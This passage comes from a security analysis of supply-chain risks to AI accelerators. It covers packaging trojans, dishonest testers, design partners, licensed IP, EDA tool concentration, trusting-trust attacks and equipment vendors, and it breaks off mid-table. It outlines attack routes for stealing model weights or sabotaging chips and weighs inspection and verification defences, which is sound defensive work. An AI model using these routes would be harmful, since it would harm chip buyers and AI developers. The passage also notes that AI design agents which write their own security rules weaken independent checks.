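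Laboratory research on chiplets is closer to the design of an accelerator, but it mostly uses simulations. *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (Chacon et al., 2022) showed how a trojan in one chiplet could change another chiplet's data in memory by abusing the messages that chiplets exchange to keep their copies of data consistent. The trojan did not need to sit between the victim and the memory. An attacker would have to build it into the chiplet during design or fabrication, and the packaging plant would only be where the altered chiplet entered the product.

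Interposers can also contain working circuits. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel et al., 2020) proposes such an "active" interposer as a defence. It checks requests between untrusted chiplets and blocks any that break its rules. A malicious interposer in the same position could presumably copy or change messages, but this is an inference from a defensive design, and doing it in a CoWoS package at full speed would be considerably harder.

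Replacing an accelerator's main logic die is the least plausible attack for someone at an OSAT, because they would first need an altered die from an advanced fab. An attacker who could get one from TSMC would have easier ways to tamper with the chip. An altered HBM stack would also be hard to get, because only a few companies make HBM, but a dishonest plant could use rejected or second-hand stacks to save money.

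The interposer and EMIB bridges are more plausible places for a hidden circuit because they carry valuable data and manufacturers can make them on older processes. An attacker who altered the interposer's masks could affect every package that used that version, far more than a worker could by swapping parts on one line. The circuit would need power, and it would still need help to send stolen data out of the building. Memory encryption would hide the data on the wires between GPU and memory.

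Sabotage needs the least skill. Someone on an assembly line could weaken joints so that packages pass their tests but fail after months of heating and cooling. The failures would probably look like poor workmanship and be too spread out over time to shut down a cluster.

### What inspection can find

X-ray images can show dies, solder joints and larger wires without opening the package. An extra die would usually stand out in a comparison with the approved design, as the second chip did in the payment cards. A very thin die is harder to see because silicon absorbs few X-rays, so its metal wiring provides most of the contrast. Large accelerators are also hard to X-ray clearly because they have many overlapping layers under a thick metal lid.

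Electrical tests can detect broken connections and sometimes the small delay that an added circuit causes on a wire. Die authentication checks for substitutes by sending each die a challenge that only the genuine die could answer, using either a secret key it holds or tiny manufacturing differences that act like a fingerprint.

| Change | X-ray | Electrical test | Die authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
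| Extra die | Often detects it | Detects it only if it disturbs signals | Usually misses it |
| Lookalike die in place of a genuine one | Usually misses it | Detects it if it behaves differently | Detects it if it lacks the key |
| Dormant circuit in the interposer | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it, as most interposers have no key |
| Altered die with a genuine key | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it |
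| Weak joints | Detects some | Detects some | Misses them |

Finding a circuit change inside a die that looks right from outside requires far more detailed imaging.

Inspectors could catch a widespread change by X-raying a random sample of packages. By the formula used for mixed memory suppliers, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including an altered package if one in 100 is altered, but only a 26% chance if one in 1,000 is. Treating these as the chances of detection assumes that inspectors recognise every altered package they examine, which is optimistic. Sampling is still useful against fleet-wide sabotage, because an attacker who wants to disable many machines must alter many packages. It is less useful against data theft, which may require only a few altered packages if they end up in the right cluster.

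OSATs are already buying more inspection machines, mainly to catch defects. Asiae reports that Intekplus, which supplies these machines, expects its order backlog to almost triple during 2026. The machines would provide better evidence of tampering if someone outside the packaging company also checked the images, because an insider who could swap a die might also be able to replace its image.

### Why a dishonest tester matters

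Testers decide which packages go to customers, so they can do harm without adding anything to them. Rekhi and colleagues call testing a "security-critical stage" because a compromised tester could release unchecked chips, including ones with trojans.

Suppose someone earlier in the chain alters 10,000 packages so crudely that an honest test would reject 95% of them. Only 500 would ship, and the 9,500 failures would alert the designer. A dishonest tester could pass all 10,000 and report normal results, so the attacker would not need to hide the change as carefully. A dishonest tester would help much less if the trojan were dormant, since an honest test would probably miss it anyway.

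Manufacturers may also load a chip's secret keys at test sites. Someone who copied those keys could make a substitute die that passed authentication, so the defence against swapped dies may depend partly on the people who test the chips. Designers can reduce this risk by having each chip generate its own key internally, so the key never leaves the die.

Outsourcing may lead one company to both assemble and test the packages. Zeng (2026) reports in *Foundry 2.0* that ASE is doing more wafer testing and on-substrate packaging because TSMC is short of capacity, and Zeng expects final and system-level testing to follow. Combining the jobs saves time and shipping, but the company would then certify its own work. A chip designer could send a random sample to another test house, or repeat some tests after the packages reach the server manufacturer. The second tester would need its own equipment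 and a trustworthy copy of the test program, because a program altered at the source would give the same false pass at both sites.

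## Who else has a hand in the design of a custom AI chip?

Google designs only part of each TPU. It decides how the processor works, then pays a partner such as Broadcom to turn that plan into a physical layout and have it manufactured. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have similar arrangements for their own accelerators. These chips also contain ready-made circuits licensed from companies such as Arm and Synopsys. Several of these suppliers work for rival AI companies at once, so two accelerators with different brands may share a designer as well as a foundry.

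Chip statistics tend to obscure the role of design partners because analysts usually group accelerators by final user. Epoch AI, for instance, names Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip as design partners but attributes the chips to Google and Amazon. This makes sense for measuring computing capacity, but a security team also needs the partners' names.

### How the work is divided

Engineers call the specification and circuit code the front end of a design. The back end covers the steps that turn that code into the layout file.

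The chip's fast external links need specialists. Inside a chip, data moves along thousands of fairly slow wires. A circuit called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) combines their signals into a few very fast ones, and another SerDes at the far end separates them. Signals this fast arrive badly distorted, and few companies can design circuits that recover them reliably. A contributor to SemiWiki's forum thinks Broadcom kept Google's business for years partly because it had the best SerDes. A forum post is weak evidence, but TrendForce's *MediaTek Advances 400G SerDes on 2nm* (2026) similarly relays a report that MediaTek used its own SerDes to win a large share of orders for Google's TPU v9.

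The table compares three custom accelerators with an Nvidia GPU, which Nvidia designs in-house.

| Task | Google TPU v7 | Amazon Trainium3 | OpenAI Jalapeño | Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Mainly Google | Amazon | OpenAI | Nvidia |
| High-speed links | Broadcom | Synopsys | Broadcom | Nvidia |
| Physical layout | Broadcom | Alchip | Broadcom | Nvidia |
| Orders to the foundry | Broadcom | Amazon for most chips, Alchip for the rest | Probably Broadcom | Nvidia |

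According to the market research firm Jon Peddie Research, Broadcom turns Google's TPU specifications into designs that a foundry can make, then oversees fabrication and packaging at TSMC. The Trainium3 column follows *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). OpenAI credits Broadcom with the "silicon implementation" of Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, and *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (Axios, 2026) confirms that OpenAI did the core design itself.

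Whoever does the layout could alter every chip of that version, just as a corrupt mask maker could. Outsiders do not know how many people at Broadcom could edit a TPU's layout. According to Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, about 57% of its 33,000 employees, or nearly 19,000 people, work in research and development. Many of them write software, and only a small fraction can have access to any one chip's design.

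Broadcom also delivers some TPUs to their users. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, reported that Anthropic would buy 400,000 TPU v7 chips from Broadcom in finished racks and rent another 600,000 from Google's cloud. Google may never handle the chips in Broadcom's racks, in which case it would have no routine chance to inspect them. The arrangement is growing, with Anthropic set to receive about 3.5 gigawatts of additional TPU capacity from 2027, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026).

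When a company designs its chip in-house, no outside firm holds the complete layout before it goes to the foundry. The company has one fewer party to trust, but an intruder in its systems might find both the code and the layout, as could happen at Nvidia. When the work passes between two companies, the customer can compare what it sent with what came back, if the contract gives it the files.

Patel and colleagues report that Amazon's Trainium3 has two versions with separate mask sets. Alchip owns the masks for one, Anita, and buys its components from TSMC. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, owns the masks and buys the components for the other, Mariana, which accounts for most of the volume. A dishonest buyer at Alchip could therefore interfere with Anita's orders without affecting Mariana's. But Alchip did about the same amount of design work on each version, so an alteration in its layout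 work could appear in either or both.

### Current partners

| Company | Chip | Outside design partners |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU v6 and earlier | Broadcom |
| Google | TPU v7 | Broadcom, reportedly with MediaTek on data links |
| Google | TPU v8 | Broadcom for training, MediaTek for inference |
| Google | TPU v9 | MediaTek for at least one version |
| Google | TPU v10 | Several, not yet confirmed |
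| Amazon | Trainium2 | Marvell |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | Alchip |
| Amazon | Trainium4 | Alchip, with Nvidia link technology in one version |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | GUC, possibly also Marvell |
| Meta | MTIA | Broadcom, with others joining |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | Broadcom |

Google has added partners fastest. In April 2026 it announced separate TPU v8 chips for training and inference. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reported that MediaTek had joined Broadcom as a design partner. The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* reported that MediaTek's inference chip is expected to cost 20–30% less, and listed Marvell and Intel as the other two partners.

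MediaTek has never confirmed that it works for Google. According to TrendForce's *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race*, MediaTek says its first custom AI chip will enter mass production in the last quarter of 2026, so its earlier work on TPU v7 was presumably on part of the chip. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* reports that MediaTek alone will work on one version of v9 and that the chip will launch in 2027. TrendForce's source, however, expects mass production in early 2028.

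In August 2026 Google also signed a deal with Marvell and received the right to buy a stake of about $12.2 billion in the company. Marvell will develop inference accelerators, network and storage controllers, and memory interfaces for Google, according to Reuters' *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026). If several of these parts end up in one system, an intruder at Marvell might be able to alter both a chip that reads the weights and one that can send them out. Analysts think AMD may work on a version of TPU v10, and *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) describes that generation as shared among several suppliers.

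Amazon changed partners after problems with Trainium2. Patel and colleagues say Marvell took too long and struggled with the interposer, so Alchip had to help. Alchip then beat Marvell in a competition for Trainium3. TrendForce instead describes Trainium3 as a joint project with both firms. Patel and colleagues' account is more convincing because they explain what Marvell proposed and why Amazon rejected it.

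A design partner's work can remain in later chips after the partner is replaced. Patel and colleagues believe Trainium3 may still contain some interface circuits from Marvell's Trainium2 design. They consider the amount commercially unimportant, but a small circuit on a chip's external links could be enough for an attacker.

The evidence for Microsoft is weaker. TrendForce's *ASIC Boom by 2027?* (2025) relays a report that Microsoft developed Maia 200 with GUC, a Taiwanese design firm. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) names Marvell as a partner on Maia without saying which version.

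TSMC has long owned about a third of GUC, so the foundry that makes Maia 200 may have a financial interest in the firm that helped design it. Owning shares doesn't give TSMC's engineers access to GUC's files, or GUC's engineers access to TSMC's fabs. A customer still has to trust two separate companies, but has less reason to assume that nobody could influence both.

Meta has worked mainly with Broadcom. By July 2026, industry sources had also named Qualcomm, Arm and MediaTek as partners (Liu 2026, *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*). Meta plans a new chip roughly every six months, so it has many chances to change partners. OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September, but Ehsan (2026) questions in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* whether Samsung took any work from Broadcom.

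In May, Tom's Hardware put Broadcom and Marvell's combined share of the market for co-designing custom AI chips at about 95%. That figure probably understates Alchip's importance. Alchip did the layout for Trainium3, but Amazon buys the components for most of the chips itself, so much of the spending never appears in Alchip's revenue. *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market* (Bajarin, 2026) puts design partners' profit margins between the teens and the mid-50s in per cent, depending on how much of the work a partner does.

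The market is also becoming less concentrated. MediaTek is aiming for 15–20% of the market in 2027, and Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* forecasts that it will account for a quarter of shipments in 2028. For Google, this limits how many TPUs an attacker at Broadcom could reach. But the same model may be trained on Broadcom's version and serve users on MediaTek's, and a thief would need access to only one version to steal it.

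Design partners compete on supply as well as engineering. Liu (2026), in *MediaTek, Marvell, Broadcom battle for ASIC supply through 2028*, reports that they are trying to secure wafers, packaging, substrates and memory. A partner that buys these for a customer may also choose which other companies handle the chip.

### Licensed circuits

Designers save time by licensing IP blocks for common tasks. Four kinds matter most in AI servers:

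| Block | Job | Main licensors | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor core | Runs software | Arm | Source code |
| SerDes | Sends data over fast links | Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave | Closed layout |
| Memory controller | Organises requests to memory | Synopsys, Cadence | Source code, plus a closed layout for the electrical interface |
| Standard cells | Provide the basic gates | TSMC, Synopsys, Cadence | Finished layouts with a model of each gate |

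Qualcomm completed its purchase of Alphawave in December 2025. Qualcomm sells its own AI accelerators, so a customer that licenses an Alphawave SerDes may now depend on a competitor. Synopsys and Cadence also sell chip design software.

Trainium3 shows how much can depend on one licensed block. Amazon designed the chip's front end but licensed its SerDes for PCIe, a common standard for links inside servers, from Synopsys. The chip uses 144 of these connections to exchange data with other accelerators, each carrying 64 gigabits a second:

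144 × 64 gigabits per second ÷ 8 ≈ 1.2 terabytes per second

All of that traffic passes through Synopsys's circuits.

A buyer that receives readable source code can search it, simulate it and turn it into logic gates with its own tools. Some licensors encrypt the code so that design software can process it but engineers can't read it. The buyer can still run many tests, but has to trust the software to interpret the encrypted code correctly.

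A SerDes usually comes as a closed layout because its performance depends on the exact shape and position of its transistors. The buyer receives the finished layout and simplified models of its timing and behaviour. Sometimes the buyer gets only an outline, and the foundry inserts the real layout later. The buyer can check that the block fits and can measure a test chip, but neither check proves that the layout contains only the circuits in the model.

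One version of Trainium4 may include an even less transparent component, a finished die from Nvidia. That version will use NVLink Fusion, a package of Nvidia technology that lets other companies' chips join Nvidia's network. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* says the package includes a chiplet that designers can build into their own products. If Amazon uses the chiplet, Nvidia would supply part of a product that competes with its own GPUs.

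Blocks can also contain other blocks. Broadcom says it licenses outside technology for some of its products, so Google may depend on firms it has no contract with.

### One Arm core in rival clouds

Arm's Neoverse V3 is a processor core for servers. Amazon put 192 of them in its Graviton5 CPU, and Microsoft put 132 in its Cobalt 200, according to Tom's Hardware. The older Neoverse V2 is in Google's Axion CPU and in Nvidia's Grace, the predecessor of Vera. These are ordinary CPUs, but they increasingly work beside accelerators. Counterpoint Research expects Arm-based CPUs to take 90% of the CPU market for servers with custom AI chips by 2029, although that would include CPUs whose makers design their own cores.

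If someone at Arm hid a change in the master source code for Neoverse V3, Amazon and Microsoft would receive it in a normal release. Each would add its own circuits around the core, produce its own layout and order its own masks. The finished chips would look different under a microscope, but both could contain the hidden logic.

Someone who changed the layout of Graviton5 instead would affect only Amazon's chip. Graviton5 and Cobalt 200 have independent layouts but share a core design, which a list of brands would not show. If someone altered core code old enough to be in both V2 and V3, the change could also reach Google's and Nvidia's chips.

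A malicious CPU core might be able to steal a model without a second altered chip, because it can read the weights as they load and it controls software that can use the network.

Nobody has publicly identified a deliberate trojan in an Arm server core, but accidental flaws show how far a design weakness can spread. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, let programs read data they should not see. It affected Intel and AMD processors and many Arm cores, and had gone unnoticed for years despite extensive testing by the designers and their customers.

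Having many customers also provides some protection, because each may examine the code. If four customers each had an independent 20% chance of finding a change, the chance that at least one would find it would be:

1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 59%

The real benefit is probably smaller, since the customers may use similar tools and each may assume that another has checked. Arm could also be tricked into sending an altered version to just one of them. Customers could detect this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the files, without revealing anything about the design. But this works only if they receive identical files, and licensors often configure a block differently for each buyer.

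### Checking someone else's design

Engineers who have a chip design's source code can check it for security flaws. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined the part of NVDLA that receives commands and forwards them to the rest of the chip. NVDLA is a small AI accelerator that Nvidia released as open source. Their automated system used language models to identify what needed protection and write tests, then ran the tests in a simulator.

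The code kept the module always ready for new commands and never checked whether the sender had permission. Of 31 test commands, the module forwarded 30 to other parts of the accelerator, and the last went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that every chip with this design is vulnerable, because other circuits may block unauthorised commands before they reach the module.

The same example shows why deliberate weaknesses are hard to catch in code review. A missing permission check adds no suspicious circuit, and it looks the same whether an engineer omitted it to keep the design simple or to help an attacker. A reviewer who sees one module at a time may also miss a trojan whose parts are harmless on their own.

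Simulation tests only the inputs engineers try, so it easily misses a rare trigger. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every possible input. An engineer might write the rule "a command without permission never reaches memory", and the software would either prove it or produce a counterexample. But the proof covers only the rules someone thought to write. Large designs also have to be checked in pieces, with assumptions about how neighbouring pieces behave, and a trojan could violate those assumptions.

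Information-flow checks can reveal a leak without anyone guessing its trigger. Engineers label some data as secret, and the software traces every route by which that data could influence an output. The checks are harder to apply to the links between accelerators, which constantly exchange weights and results, because a trojan that copied secrets into this permitted traffic might look legitimate. Most such checks also ignore leaks through power use, which the source code does not describe.

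Customers can check a partner's layout work with a related method called equivalence checking, which proves that the gates the partner produced do the same calculations as the customer's original code. This would be a strong defence against a simple logic change at Alchip or Broadcom, if the customer runs the check itself on the final files. It would not find a weakness already in the original code or inside the partner's own closed blocks.

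| Check | With readable source code | With a closed layout |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Can find suspicious logic and missing checks | Not possible |
| Simulation | Finds problems that the chosen inputs trigger | Tests only the licensor's model |
| Formal verification | Covers all inputs, for the rules engineers write | Proves rules about the model only |
| Information-flow check | Finds unexpected routes for secret data | Must assume what happens inside the block |
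| Equivalence check | Compares the gates with the code | Needs a trusted description to compare against |

A buyer that cannot inspect a block can sometimes limit the data the block can read. A SerDes only has to move bits, so encryption and authentication inside the accelerator could protect data from it, as they could from memory stacks and NICs. A processor core has to work on unencrypted data, so the same approach can't protect against an altered core, which makes access to source code much more important for cores than for a SerDes.

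## How far do all chip designers depend on the same design software?

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply the design software behind nearly every advanced chip. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Broadcom and Alchip need it, as do companies that send their designs to Samsung or Intel instead of TSMC. A corrupted design tool could therefore affect more kinds of chip than any one foundry makes. However, hiding a change in an accelerator that would be useful to an attacker would be difficult, and the risk depends largely on whether designers check one vendor's output with another vendor's tool.

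### What the tools do to a design

Engineers first run the chip's code in a simulator, which calculates how the chip would respond to chosen inputs. Simulators are too slow to run much real software on a whole AI chip, so teams also use emulators, large machines whose hardware imitates the new design. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong estimate in *EDA Market Primer* (2026) that a flagship AI chip needs 6 to 12 months of continuous emulation.

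A synthesis tool then turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Next, a place-and-route tool positions the gates and draws the wires, which takes dozens of attempts over two or three months. The tool also changes the netlist, for example by adding the network that carries the clock signal around the chip, as *How a chip is designed* explains.

After these changes, engineers use an equivalence checker to prove that the gates still do what the code describes. Timing tools check that signals arrive on time. The final checks compare the layout with the netlist and with the foundry's manufacturing rules, which number more than 25,000 at 3 nm.

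| Step | Effect on the design | Leading tools, with estimated shares |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Inspects it | Synopsys VCS (45–50%), Cadence Xcelium (40–45%) |
| Emulation | Inspects it | Cadence Palladium (55–60%), Synopsys ZeBu (35–40%) |
| Synthesis | Rewrites it | Synopsys Design Compiler (84–85%) |
| Placement and routing | Rewrites it | Synopsys Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus |
| Equivalence checking | Inspects it | Synopsys Formality, Cadence Conformal |
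| Timing sign-off | Inspects it | Synopsys PrimeTime (over 90%) |
| Final layout checks | Inspects it | Siemens Calibre (over 85%) |

The shares come from Kundojjala and colleagues. Shortly before a design goes to the foundry, software adds "dummy fill", small shapes with no electrical function that keep each layer flat. Siemens, whose software checks most layouts, also sells a fill tool in its Calibre family, so its software edits some of the layouts it checks. Extra metal could disturb a signal, but a complicated circuit would be hard to disguise as fill.

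### Three vendors and the foundries' requirements

Kundojjala and colleagues put the three vendors' combined share at over 85% of an $18 billion market in 2025. Their revenue figures imply about 44% for Synopsys, 29% for Cadence and 13% for Siemens. TrendForce forecast 30%, 32% and 13% for the same year, with 25% for everyone else. The estimates probably differ partly because Kundojjala and colleagues include sales from Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in July 2025.

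Revenue shares understate each vendor's reach, because one chip usually passes through tools from several vendors. If the shares in the table describe designs, the proportion that uses Design Compiler, PrimeTime and Calibre together is at least:

84% + 90% + 85% − 200% = 59%

Siemens has the smallest revenue of the three, but its layout checker handles most advanced chips.

Foundries reinforce this pattern. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, TSMC, Samsung and Intel require layouts to be "Calibre-clean", meaning they pass Calibre's checks. The requirement may be looser in practice, because TSMC runs a certification programme with all three vendors for its newest processes. Announcements from Synopsys (2025) and a report in Digital Engineering 24/7 show that TSMC has certified rival layout checkers for its A16 process. Still, Calibre's share suggests few designers rely on those rivals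 alone.

Siemens (2026) explains that a certified tool's results match the behaviour of real silicon closely enough to base a design on them. A certified tool could still contain malicious code. A Siemens manager told the industry association SEMI that the foundry also writes the rules that the layout checker applies. Those rules test whether a fab can print the layout, so a layout containing a trojan would pass if it met them.

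### The 2025 restriction on sales to China

On 23 May 2025 the US Department of Commerce sent Cadence a letter requiring a licence to supply chip design (EDA) software to anyone in China, or to Chinese military users anywhere. The department cited a risk of military use, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). Synopsys received its own letter on 29 May. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all suspended sales and technical access in China. Together they supplied more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

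The department withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, after trade talks between the two governments. The same day, Synopsys (2025) announced that it was restoring access. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted a similar statement from Cadence.

Within a week, Chinese designers had lost access to most of the leading suppliers in their market, and local vendors compete mainly on older processes. Subscriptions deepen the dependence, because a customer that stops paying eventually loses the software. The restriction is strong evidence that Chinese designers depend on the leading vendors for supply, but it lasted less than six weeks, too short to show how long a design team could manage without them. On tampering, it confirms only that EDA vendors keep some control over their customers' tools after the sale.

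### Thompson's compiler

The classic argument about corrupted tools is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson described changing a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into instructions a computer can run, so that it would recognise Unix's login program and compile it to accept a second password that he knew.

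Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed that change. So Thompson added another, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever someone compiled a new version. He compiled the altered source once with the normal compiler and installed the result as the official version. He could then delete both changes from the source. Clean source code now produced a corrupted compiler, and the login program stayed compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

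Like a compiler, a synthesis tool turns readable code into output that nobody could read in full, in this case logic gates. It could be made to detect a suitable circuit and add gates that are not in the code, and reviewing the code would not reveal them. A place-and-route tool could be made to do something similar later in the design process.

The self-copying step is less important for chips, since an attacker who controls a vendor's releases can corrupt each one, but it does widen the list of tools to worry about. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrated a self-copying attack through a small utility that tidies up finished programs, and the attack survived the process that builds the core of NixOS, a version of Linux. EDA vendors build their products with ordinary compilers and utilities, so an attack on those could reach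 a chip design tool indirectly.

### Research on malicious chip tools

Published demonstrations show that malicious design software can compromise a chip, but only on a modest scale so far. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), a survey, describes a malicious tool for FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers configure after manufacture. The tool hid its change until it wrote the final configuration file, so the intermediate files still matched the original design. The resulting hardware let a program gain privileges it should not have had. The demonstration used free software for Lattice's iCE40 family, whose largest chips have fewer than 8,000 logic cells. A flagship processor has 50 to 200 billion transistors.

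In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) studied attacks that enter through the software components inside EDA tools. They combined known software attacks with known attacks on chip designs to get 717 possible paths. Based on their study of open-source tools, they rated the feasibility of 60 paths as high, 346 as medium and 311 as low. The ratings measure how much evidence supports each path, and most of the paths remain untested.

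Hidden trojans and backdoors made up the largest group in the model, with 216 paths, but none of them were among the 60 highly feasible paths. Those 60 involved disrupting the design process or tampering with the design in other ways.

Hashmat and colleagues carried out three attacks on Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, using synthetic designs. One copied the design as Yosys read it, another stopped Yosys from reading the right file, and the third inserted an invalid component that made later steps fail. The attacks show that a compromised component can control what a synthesis tool reads, but they are far from demonstrating a working trojan that survives all the checks on a commercial accelerator.

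Commercial tools also contain outside software. Cadence acknowledges that open-source components may introduce vulnerabilities into its products. In Yosys, an open-source design tool, more than 90% of the functions in the main program came from third-party libraries, so trusting the tool means trusting many people besides its developers.

Design files can also be used to attack design tools. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) describes files that exploit flaws in EDA software to take over the computer running it. The files add no suspicious circuit to the chip, so hardware checks don't detect them. A supplier of a circuit block might use such a file to enter a customer's design network and then interfere with other tools there.

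### Could a hidden change reach a real accelerator?

Chip companies can keep their design networks off the internet, which makes it harder for a corrupted tool to send designs out or receive instructions. The tools that Hashmat and colleagues tested needed only ordinary user permissions and opened no network connections. But isolation does little to protect against a tool that alters a design, because the company sends the altered layout to the foundry through the approved route.

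Timing limits an attacker more. Chips take one to two years to design, and teams avoid changing tools late in a project because they would have to repeat every later step. Different companies therefore use different releases at any moment. A single corrupted release would affect only the designs whose final versions passed through it, so an attacker might need access to a vendor for years to reach the whole fleet.

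The attacker also has to write the malicious code without knowing which designs it will process, whereas Thompson knew exactly which program to look for. An attacker at an EDA vendor could look for a widely licensed circuit, and the vendors sell many of these themselves. Software can also choose hiding places automatically. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes a program that finds rarely active parts of large netlists and adds trojan-like patterns to them. The machine-learning detectors tested in the paper failed to find these patterns.

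Their patterns were deliberately designed to leave the chip's visible behaviour unchanged, so the program hid a circuit but did not have to make it useful. Making a hidden circuit useful would be much harder for theft than for sabotage.

Whichever tool made the change, the later checks would have to miss it:

| Corrupted tool | Possible harm | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Adds or changes gates | Equivalence check against the code |
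| Placement and routing | Changes the layout only | Comparison of layout and netlist |
| Placement and routing | Changes layout and netlist together | Equivalence check on the final netlist |
| Timing checker | Approves a circuit that is too slow | A second timing tool, or tests of finished chips |
| Equivalence checker | Hides another tool's change | A second equivalence checker |

The timing case, which Hashmat and colleagues discuss as speculation, shows how a tool that only inspects a design could still help a saboteur.

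Comparing the layout with the netlist usually involves two vendors already, because Siemens makes the dominant checker and its rivals make the main layout tools. But a place-and-route tool could pass this comparison by altering both files consistently. The main defence against added logic is then the equivalence checker. It covers every possible input, so a trojan cannot evade an uncompromised checker by having a rare trigger.

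### How often do designers check across vendors?

No public figures directly measure how far chip designers depend on the same software, but the available evidence suggests that many use one vendor for both synthesis and equivalence checking. The technical reason is that synthesis tools rearrange logic so heavily that a checker may fail to confirm that the result is equivalent to the original. Synopsys advertises that its checker, Formality, can handle the optimisations made by its own synthesis tools. Broadcom, which lays out Google's TPUs, has used Formality to sign off designs, according to another Synopsys page.

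Price encourages the same choice, because large customers buy bundles and a second vendor's checker can look like an unnecessary expense. In early 2023 Synopsys claimed that roughly two-thirds of 3 nm designs used its tools exclusively. Calibre's large share of final layout checking makes that hard to take literally, so Synopsys was probably excluding that step. If its claim covered equivalence checking, at most about a third of those designs used a rival's tool for that step.

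Many companies could add a rival checker. Cadence said in late 2022 that all of the top 20 semiconductor companies used its digital design software. The obstacles are time and effort. Cadence warns that equivalence checks on large designs can take a long time and are sometimes inconclusive. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes teams under pressure to cut validation from years to months. Running a rival checker once, on the final netlist, would take much less time and effort than running it after every revision.

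The check can still catch tampering when one vendor supplies both the synthesis tool and the checker, because someone on the synthesis team might have no access to the checker's code. But an intruder who controlled the system that builds and releases both products could corrupt them together. An attacker may therefore have to compromise one trust point or two, depending on how the vendor separates its teams.

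*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) offers a similar remedy for Thompson's attack. A second, independent compiler rebuilds the suspect compiler from its source, and the rebuilt version then compiles that source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the result should match it exactly. Two synthesis tools normally produce different gates from the same code, so chip designers need an equivalence checker to test whether the two sets of gates do the same thing.

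*TPAD* (2015) proposes a defence for designers who trust none of their tools. They add circuits that check the main circuit for errors, and run the two parts through the tools separately so that no tool processes the complete design. A corrupted tool could still alter the main circuit, but it would lack the information needed to hide the change from the checking circuits. The method requires extra circuits and rules out some optimisation, which makes it unattractive for accelerators that compete on speed and power.

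### Updates, cloud services and AI agents

EDA subscriptions include updates, which customers download from the vendor. Digital signatures let them detect a file that someone changed in transit, but not one that an intruder changed before the vendor signed it. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, installed an update that intruders had corrupted in this way.

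In 2015 the EDA vendor Synopsys disclosed that outsiders had gained access to products and licence files on the system it used to deliver software to customers. It did not report that they had altered anything, and no publicly known attack has used an EDA vendor's tool to change a customer's chip. The incident is still good evidence that attackers can get close to the delivery channel.

Running design software in the cloud adds another company that must be trusted. By 2025 Siemens and TSMC had certified seven groups of sign-off tools, including Calibre, to run in the cloud, according to I-Connect007's *Siemens, TSMC Extend Collaboration to Drive Semiconductor Design Innovation*. Siemens (2025) names Amazon's cloud as the host. A chip company that uses it may be putting its layout on computers run by a competitor in AI hardware. Without strong isolation, someone with enough access to those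 computers could copy the design, or change the tool for just one customer, and other customers would have no chance to notice the change.

AI is now taking over some of the engineers' work. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate Synopsys's tools (Synopsys, 2026). *OpenAI 同新思达成合作，共同开发 GPT-Synopsys 芯片设计模型* (杨, 2026) reports that the model's agents will run the tools, interpret results, make changes and try again before engineers review the outcome. Futurum Group's *EDA Vendors Race to Align With TSMC’s Angstrom-Era Roadmap at Technology Symposium* also describes AI products from Cadence and Siemens, including a Siemens system that coordinates several agents.

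OpenAI also designs its own accelerator, so a rival that adopted GPT-Synopsys would depend on a competitor's model. If an agent can edit the original code, equivalence checks would miss a harmful change there, and engineers would have to rely on code review and security rules. If the same agent also writes the security rules, they are much less useful as a separate check.

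## What access do equipment makers have to the fabs?

Fabs buy their machines from vendors, which service the machines for years afterwards. Five vendors supply most of this equipment: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Vendors' engineers work inside the fabs, and vendors' software runs the machines. A vendor could therefore stop production or spoil wafers at many fabs. Adding a useful trojan would be much harder, because most of the machines are given no information about what a circuit does.

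### Who makes the machines

Yole Group, a market research firm, estimates that worldwide fab equipment sales were $129 billion in 2025 and expects them to reach about $162 billion in 2026. The Machine Behind AI puts the five firms' combined share of the market at 70–75%.

| Company | Main equipment | Strongest position |
|---|---|---|
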